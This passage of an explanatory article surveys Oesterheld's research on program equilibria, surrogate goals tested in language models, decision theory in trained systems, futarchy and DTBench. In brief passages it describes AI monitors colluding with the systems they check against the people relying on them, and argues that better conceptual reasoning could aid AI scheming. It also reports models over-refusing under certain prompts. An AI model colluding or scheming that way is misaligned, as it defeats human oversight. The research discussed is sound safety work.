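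Filan also objected that the ε program cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, when it could safely exploit that program. One proof-based design, PrudentBot, avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The ε program defects against such a program only with probability 1 − ε, so PrudentBot must accept that probability as sufficient for the two to cooperate. Oesterheld was less sure that cooperating with unconditional cooperators is a mistake, because a strategic opponent might pick her program at random from a list that starts with an unconditional cooperator and in which each later program checks how its opponent treats the previous one.

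### Three pirates and two lawyers

With three players, simulation can go on forever. If every program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts almost two more on average when ε is small. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer calculate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in 2025) that for ε below ½ the process ends with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 11% when ε is 0.1. The process does end if each program simulates only one of the others, picked at random, but then a program that sees another player defect can't tell whether that player defected first or was punishing someone else. This matters in games where punishment has to target the right player.

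Cooper and colleagues have each program randomly draw the number of an imaginary round. The program then simulates the others only at earlier rounds, by controlling the random numbers they receive. A program in the first round acts without simulating anyone, so the process always ends. If all the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her.

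Without shared random numbers, programs cannot achieve some of these outcomes. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone takes 14 and leaves the others nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, the lawyers enforce a fair split, and after fees everyone has 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability ¾. The other two programs simulate her separately, so one simulation may show her defecting while the other shows her cooperating. If each hires a lawyer with probability ¾, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and she averages 10.75 pieces. If they punish her by defecting instead, she averages about 10.66. Both averages are above the 10 she gets when all cooperate, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

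Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition about halting, programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness, although the fragile exact-copy programs can.

### Agents that see only how alike they are

Companies will rarely publish all the code of their AI systems. Full transparency can also allow bad outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma above, there is a program equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. The first player gets 1.8 and the second gets 3.4. The first player accepts this because any other program would lead to mutual defection, which gives each player only 1.

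*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), which Oesterheld and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, gives the agents much less information. Each sees only a single, possibly noisy number that measures how different their policies are. This is close to the situation of Hofstadter's similar reasoners, except that these agents receive a signal of how similar they are.

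In the main example, each player chooses a threshold, and her agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no higher than that threshold. The difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each agent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both players choose 1, both agents always cooperate and each player gets 3. If you alone lower yours to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so your agent defects whenever its noise is above 0.8, which is 20% of the time. This raises your payoff by 0.2. But the gap also makes the other agent defect 10% of the time, which lowers your payoff by 0.3. You end up with 2.9, so you are better off staying at 1.

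The main theorem, which is much more general, shows that with a suitable measure of difference, agents that see only the measured value can reach every cooperative outcome that fully transparent agents can. But the proof uses a measure that equals 0 for one particular pair of policies and 1 if either player submits anything else, which is close to the old test for exact copies. The threshold example is better evidence that a rough signal can be enough. Another result addresses the unfair equilibria. In symmetric games where each player's action contributes separately to the payoffs, and under some natural conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff.

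Agents don't easily learn to cooperate. When Oesterheld and colleagues randomly initialized two agents and trained them in turn to respond as well as possible to each other, the agents generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation when they were first pretrained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies.

### Surrogate goals

Two agents that fail to reach a deal may carry out threats that hurt everyone. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues credit a proposal for limiting the damage to Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a person gives an AI agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the person cares about.

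Suppose Bob's business is run by an AI agent. Alice tells the agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking him. Bob could give his agent a second aim, called a surrogate goal, which is to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent gives in, the result is the same as before. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses the same $100, but Bob is unharmed. If the advertisements would cost Bob $500 in sales and his agent refuses three threats in ten, the surrogate goal saves him $150 per threat on average, at no cost to Alice.

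The surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, an idea from a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game is played that leaves no player worse off, however the original game would have gone. Bob doesn't need to estimate how likely his agent is to give in, or whether Alice would have made a threat at all, as he would if he wanted to pay her to leave him alone. Alice would have reason to resist a commitment never to give in, because it would take away something she might have won, but the surrogate goal leaves her no worse off.

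This works only if Alice believes that the agent really minds her burning money. If she suspects it doesn't, she will go back to threatening the advertisements. She may have reason to suspect this, since the agent could work out that burning money doesn't hurt Bob and become more willing to refuse.

Even if Alice believes that Bob's agent has the surrogate goal, Bob may not benefit. If his agent cares equally about both threats, Alice has no reason to prefer either, so she may still threaten to run the advertisements. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to that threat. But if Alice then overlooks the surrogate goal through incompetence, his agent will refuse more often than he would have wanted, and she will run the advertisements. The two threats must also cost Alice the same, because if burning money were cheaper, she would have a reason to make more threats.

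### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In their April 2026 paper, Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens to spread damaging rumours about him or, in the surrogate version, to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threat affects nothing anyone cares about.

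They compared four methods:

- a single prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, so that the model responds to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones
- a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and then responds to the translation, with each step in a separate conversation
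- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translating

Because the conversations are separate, the model that makes the final decision is never shown the surrogate threat, so it can't reason that burning money is harmless.

The main measure compared the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the ordinary threat with the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The difference was squared and averaged over the scenarios, so a score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about three percentage points. The researchers sampled each model 20 times per scenario. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, followed closely by the three-step procedure, and the single prompt was much worse. The ranking was the same across models, although GPT-3.5 refused to translate so often that the three-step procedure produced answers for only 55 of the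 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal should not change how an agent behaves when nobody is making a threat. An agent that campaigned against artists who burn banknotes, for example, would waste its owner's resources. To test for such changes, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but faced no threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The single prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when they didn't, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The single prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions. The researchers favour the three-step procedure because its side effects were smaller.

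The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones. Some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the task trivial, and others gave in to pointless ones, so the researchers adjusted the prompts until the responses varied sensibly. The experiment had no real threatener, so it showed that an agent can treat two threats alike, but not that a threatener would believe this and switch to the harmless threat. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from an agent with each kind of threat.

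### Influence on cooperative AI

Oesterheld was assistant director of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab by the time he spoke to Filan in 2023. That year he and Conitzer published an agenda paper, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, in the AAAI proceedings. Cooper and colleagues cite it for the view that standard game theory may fit AI agents poorly because it was not developed for players who can read each other's code. The similarity paper and the surrogate-goals experiment also cite it. Oesterheld co-wrote all of these, so the citations are evidence of a continuous research programme more than of outside influence. The same caution applies to his and his collaborators' claims of originality. Cooper and colleagues wrote that his ε program "stands out for its simplicity and robustness", and he and his coauthors on the 2026 paper knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals.

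Other researchers have built on these papers. In 2023 Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton adapted the ε program to let players commit to disclosing private information, and in 2024 they extended safe Pareto improvements to program games. Clifton later joined Oesterheld on the surrogate-goals experiment, so this work comes from a fairly small group of researchers. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes Oesterheld's simulation method as one of the field's two standard approaches, alongside proof, but criticizes it because it can take a long time to run.

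The blog's own part in this work is harder to trace. These researchers cite the papers, and the clearest direct link is a 2018 write-up, hosted on the blog's site, of how the ε program performed in a tournament. The blog's earlier work on superrationality addresses a similar question about similar agents, but Oesterheld told Filan that the superrationality literature is related to program equilibrium and "to some extent independent".

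*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), the most recent work to build on the papers, treats cooperation between AI agents as a danger. It considers safety schemes in which one AI system checks another. If each system is tempted to report the other, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual cooperation means that they collude against the people relying on them. It discusses the similarity-based games as an earlier model of partial transparency. In its own model, a designer decides how much each program learns about its opponent, and the programs reason mainly by proof. More transparency led to more cooperation in the experiments, so a designer who wants AI systems to check each other may need to limit what they know about one another.

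## Which decision theory a trained system follows, 2018 to 2026

Most AI systems learn how to act from reward, but they may end up following a decision theory even though nobody writes one into them. In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) considered a learner that faces many similar Newcomb-like problems and repeats whatever has brought the highest reward so far, a procedure known as the law of effect. Such a learner comes to make the choices that EDT recommends.

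### Repeating what has worked

The proof is so short that Oesterheld calls it trivial. Suppose the learner has taken an act n times and received the rewards r₁ to rₙ. Its record for that act is the average

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n.

If the problems are alike and n is large, this average is close to the expected reward given the act. EDT ranks acts by that quantity, so a learner that takes the act with the highest average does what EDT recommends.

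If a learner tries each act 100 times in Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing typically brings the million in 99 rounds and two-boxing in only one. The average payoffs then match EDT's expected values of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The learner then one-boxes because of these averages, without any estimate of whether its choice caused the money to be there.

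A causalist can accept all this and still sort the same 200 rounds by what was in the opaque box. Within each group, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. So the record doesn't show which theory is right. Oesterheld claimed only that his result helps people understand EDT and predict how simple AI systems will behave. He added that many people are surprised to hear EDT described as doing what has worked.

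The following month he published a short, related blog post, *The law of effect, randomization and Newcomb's problem*. Randomisation matters because a learner has to try both acts before it can compare them. If it chooses between them by tossing a coin whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee, her predictions are no better than chance in those rounds. The opaque box is then full equally often for both acts, so two-boxing earns $1,000 more on average.

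### When the predictor knows only your habits

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, a 2021 paper by Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and one other co-author, studies this kind of learner. It begins with the example of self-driving cars. Cautious driving may do well in a trial where the car chooses at random each day between caution and aggression. But once other drivers know that the cars are always cautious, they cut the cars off, and caution does worse than it did in the trial. The result of an act thus depends on both the act and the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each act.

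In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent will one-box, but not what it will do this time. The opaque box holds 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty, and the other box always holds 5. For any fixed p, one-boxing is worth 10p on average and two-boxing is worth 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

so the best policy is always to one-box, which earns 10.

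A standard reinforcement learner keeps a running estimate of each act's payoff, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. If it one-boxes with probability p = 0.9, its estimates will approach 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing. It therefore two-boxes more often, which lowers p and both estimates. It can settle only at p = 0, where it earns 5.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the learner's estimates become accurate and its experiments become rare, it can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one whose every act is the best available given that the learner has that policy. One-boxing is not ratifiable. Neither is cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with the same policy, because a ratifiable policy there has to be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing only her own choice.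 A learner that stops experimenting early can get stuck on one-boxing, since it may never find out what two-boxing would bring.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, Death waits in whichever of two cities he predicts you will choose, and the only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate cannot follow that policy. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning, learners kept switching moves but stayed with each one for longer and longer.

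The 2018 and 2021 results are compatible because they concern different settings. In the 2018 setting, the learner assigns values to whatever the predictor predicts, whether that is an act or a whole policy. In the 2021 setting, it chooses a policy but assigns values to single acts, and the predictor sees only the policy. Bell and colleagues consider the 2021 setting more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities. If they are right, ordinary reinforcement learning often pushes a system towards the acts that CDT recommends, even though the 2018 note suggests otherwise.

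Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that maximise a score from an overseer, and found that their behaviour can depend on both the agent's decision theory and the overseer's. If the overseer uses CDT to score a choice in Newcomb's problem without looking in the opaque box, she gives two-boxing the higher score. The agent's choice causes its score, so it two-boxes even if its own theory is EDT. If she waits and bases the score on what the agent won, the agent's own theory determines its choice.

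### Futarchy

An institution can follow a decision theory without anyone in it believing that theory. Under futarchy, which the economist Robin Hanson devised, betting markets choose between policies. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a 2025 post by the blogger Dynomight, gives the example of Tesla's board deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. People bet on Tesla's share price in two markets. All bets in one are cancelled unless Musk is fired, and all bets in the other unless he stays. The board then takes the option with the higher predicted price.

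A bet counts only if its condition comes true, so a sensible trader prices it at the expected result *given* that the board takes that option. A board that picks the option with the higher price is therefore choosing by EDT's rule. Oesterheld pointed this out in 2017, using Newcomb's problem as his example. Two years earlier, the LessWrong writer Anders_H had concluded in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* that an agent who follows CDT cannot use such markets to make decisions.

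The 2025 dispute was about how much this matters. In one of Dynomight's cases, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher market price, and a bet on that coin pays $1 for heads. A day before the markets close, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. Until then, a bet on B is worth almost $1, because if B turns out to be the tails coin, nobody will flip it and the traders will get their money back. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, and traders bid B far above A, although A was the better coin.

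Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, replied that the bias arises only when information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. The price in Bailey's markets was right by the time they closed. Dynomight had a second version in which the bias lasts until the end. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the markets resolve at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organisers reveal coin B. If traders expect B to stay ahead until a reveal, a bet on it is worth 0.59 ÷ 0.795, or about 74 cents, so a market that resolves early picks the worse coin. Hanson proposes splitting the choice into steps, with a fresh market before each possible decision and "wait" as one of the options. He also recommends letting insiders trade and announcing decisions just before making them.

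These remedies would help an evidentialist as much as a causalist. Someone who has to pick a coin knowing only the public odds should pick A under either theory. The market goes wrong because its prices depend on a choice that better-informed people will make later. In Newcomb's problem, no information arrives between the price and the decision, so even with Hanson's fixes, bets on one-boxing would still trade near a million dollars. Whether that price is a flaw depends on whether you accept EDT.

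A later critic of futarchy argues that traders can create harmful correlations on their own. Suppose someone proposes a $500 million bronze bull for Times Square, and traders believe the market would approve it only in a booming economy. Approval then becomes evidence of a boom, bets on approval rise, and the market approves a statue that makes the country slightly poorer. Hanson accepts that prices are unbiased if bets count only when a coin toss makes the decision. But suppose a coin toss decides 1% of the time, and officials follow the market in 80% of the remaining cases. A contractor could then push up the market price of its own bid and win the contract about 79% of the time, while risking its money only 0.5% of the time.

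### What language models know and what they prefer

Language models learn from human text before they learn from reward, and that text includes decades of argument about Newcomb's problem. In December 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues released DTBench to test how models reason about such problems. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them original and written by Oesterheld. A second expert checked every answer.

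Of these, 407 are capability questions with objectively correct answers. In a typical one, the model reads about a situation, such as a game against a copy of itself, and has to say what EDT or CDT would recommend. The other 130 are attitude questions, such as whether to one-box in Newcomb's problem, and have no agreed answer. In one, the model reads that LessWrong users typically endorse one-boxing and then has to say whether it favours CDT. Most attitude questions don't separate EDT from FDT or UDT, so an "EDT" answer often means only "not CDT".

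In the 2024 results, models that scored better on the capability questions and on general tests of ability were also more likely to one-box. The researchers tested whether this was because all models lean equally towards EDT and weaker ones make more mistakes in applying it. They compared capability and attitude questions about the same scenario, and found that a model's overall ability still helped to predict its attitude after accounting for how well it understood that scenario.

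*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the capability questions right in August 2026. Guessing gets 40%. The capability half of the benchmark can therefore no longer separate the best models.

A follow-up that year found that the correlation between models' capability scores and their preference against CDT was strongest for Anthropic, at 0.97 across successive Claude models, compared with 0.55 for OpenAI's models and 0.8 for all companies together. Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicted the preference just as well (also 0.97), so ability may not be the cause. Anything that grew steadily from one Claude to the next would show the same correlation. Readers suggested that Anthropic trains on more text from LessWrong, or that other companies train on Claude's output, but nobody has established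 the cause.

In early 2026, another writer informally put the questions to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven one-boxed, and all seven answered one third in the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erase her memory in between, and ask her how likely heads is. The self-indication assumption gives the answer one third, and under the same assumption Treutlein's blackmail victim still pays.

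The writer then replaced the million with $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010, so EDT recommends two-boxing unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok did the same calculation as DeepSeek but still chose one box, which looks more like a habit of one-boxing than an application of EDT. In the smoking lesion case, every model that answered chose to smoke, as CDT and FDT recommend, and as EDT does if the tickle defence works. There were only a handful of conversations, and each model answered all its questions in the same chat.

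Wording can change the answers too. Claude Fable 5 chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked in the abstract which decision theory is correct. In a separate test of philosophical questions, it two-boxed by default and one-boxed only when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers. So some of what DTBench records as a model's attitude may be deference to whoever the model takes to be the authority.

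### Training a model against its copies

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether training models in games with one another would change their views about decision theory. A 2026 experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a first answer. The researchers trained the model on 32 prompts, each describing a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of itself. A player that cooperates loses one point, and the copy gains two.

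For each prompt, the model produced 16 answers. The researchers scored each answer by the average points it would earn against the other 15, then reinforced those above the group's average and discouraged those below it. Suppose 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperating answer earns (2 × 11 − 15)/15, or about 0.47 points, and a defecting one earns (2 × 12)/15 = 1.6. The average is 0.75, so training makes defection more likely. The same happens with any other mixture, until all 16 defect and earn nothing. The model, which can also discuss philosophy, thus moves towards a ratifiable policy, as Bell and colleagues described.

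Early in training, Kimi would often notice that its copy was bound to reason as it did, and cooperate. After 70 steps of training the change had spread beyond the games:

| Measure | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Naming CDT as the correct theory, in 1,000 answers | 3.4 times as likely |
| DTBench attitude questions | 24 moved from EDT to CDT, 2 the other way |
| Calling cooperation with a twin irrational | from 0 to 18 answers out of 20 |
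| Saying that LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game | 0 out of 20 before and after |

On balance, Kimi now favoured only CDT on about a third of the attitude questions where it had favoured only EDT. The last two rows don't fit together well, because most LessWrong users recommend cooperating in that game. When the question mentioned LessWrong, Kimi reasoned its way back to their view, so its new opinion was neither firm nor consistent.

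The researchers chose a set-up that would show the effect with few resources. They think companies are very unlikely to train on copies of the twin prisoner's dilemma, and that the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in more varied games. But companies may do far more such training, and nobody has a good estimate of the net effect. A little training in the opposite direction might also undo any shift towards CDT.

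### The plan to keep AI systems from drifting into CDT

The experiment followed a proposal that Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen had made on Manifund soon after they published DTBench. They wanted to keep AI systems from adopting CDT by accident. An AI that follows CDT could lose its resources to schemes like the Adversarial Offer, and it would miss gains from cooperating with similar agents, including the distant agents involved in ECL. They argued that even an AI with bad goals would do less harm if it cooperated, because some of the civilisations it dealt with would partly share human values.

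They thought the work should not be left to later, more intelligent AI systems. An agent that follows CDT will generally want its future self to follow something close to CDT, so greater intelligence would not necessarily correct the mistake. Most people know little about decision theory and find it easier to ask a chatbot than an expert, so users could also adopt the views of early AI systems. Companies might train models towards CDT without noticing, through games between agents or textbooks that assume it. The planned remedies were system prompts, instructions for the people who rate models' answers, and new training text with good reasoning about decision problems.

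The three sought up to $800,000. Nguyen's Manifund account lists five donations totaling $80,050 and a later withdrawal of the whole sum. The money was mainly for Cooper's salary.

Some of the proposal's premises have held up poorly. One was that AI systems were bad at reasoning about decision theory and would probably stay relatively bad at it, but less than two years later a model got nearly all of DTBench's capability questions right. The preferences of released models have also moved away from CDT without any such intervention. The case for urgency is now weaker, although the Kimi result is still a reason for concern because it shows that a particular kind of training can reverse the trend.

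It is also hard to tell whether success would be good. The backer who called the project "sign uncertain" did so partly because acausal interactions are hard to think about. Attitudes on a questionnaire may not carry over to what a model does when something is at stake, and Fable's answers suggest that they don't always carry over from one questionnaire to another. Cooperation between copies is also undesirable when one copy is supposed to check another. The three proposers acknowledge that companies might deliberately train some systems towards CDT to make them easier to control, and think their plans could allow for that.

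### From decision theory to conceptual reasoning

The team moved to a broader problem while looking for ways to get AI to help with this research. Much of the work was philosophical, and Nguyen said in a progress update that they wanted useful AI assistants for it as early as possible. They now work at Redwood Research on what they call conceptual reasoning, which is reasoning about questions where nobody can run an experiment or check a proof, so progress depends on argument. Cooper argues that AI safety needs a lot of it, partly because systems more capable than any human have no obvious precedent and people may have to get some decisions right the first time.

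The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues built with Anthropic, combines three tests. DTBench's capability questions and ACCoRD each make up 20% of the score. ACCoRD checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for instance whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The remaining 60% comes from LMCA, a collection of 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts. Human experts rated each argument, and a model scores well if its ratings agree with theirs. LMCA doesn't require knowing whether a position is right, since people who disagree about Newcomb's problem can still agree that a particular argument is bad.

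Experts don't agree perfectly, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible judge would score about 85 out of 100 on LMCA and about 91 on the whole index. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6. Scores had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024. LMCA depends heavily on Cooper's judgment, because she rated all but 16 of the arguments herself. She and several others independently rated about 50 of them, then spent seven or eight hours discussing the results. They agreed with one another much more than models agreed with them.

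A higher score may not make AI safer. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that their weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps them from scheming (secretly working against the people who oversee them). The Redwood post that williawa is answering concedes that better conceptual reasoning could speed up scheming, and calls this a more important drawback than any effect on the pace of AI progress, but says the benefit to safety research will probably be larger. The index can't settle that disagreement, because it measures how well a model judges arguments, not what the model would use that skill for.
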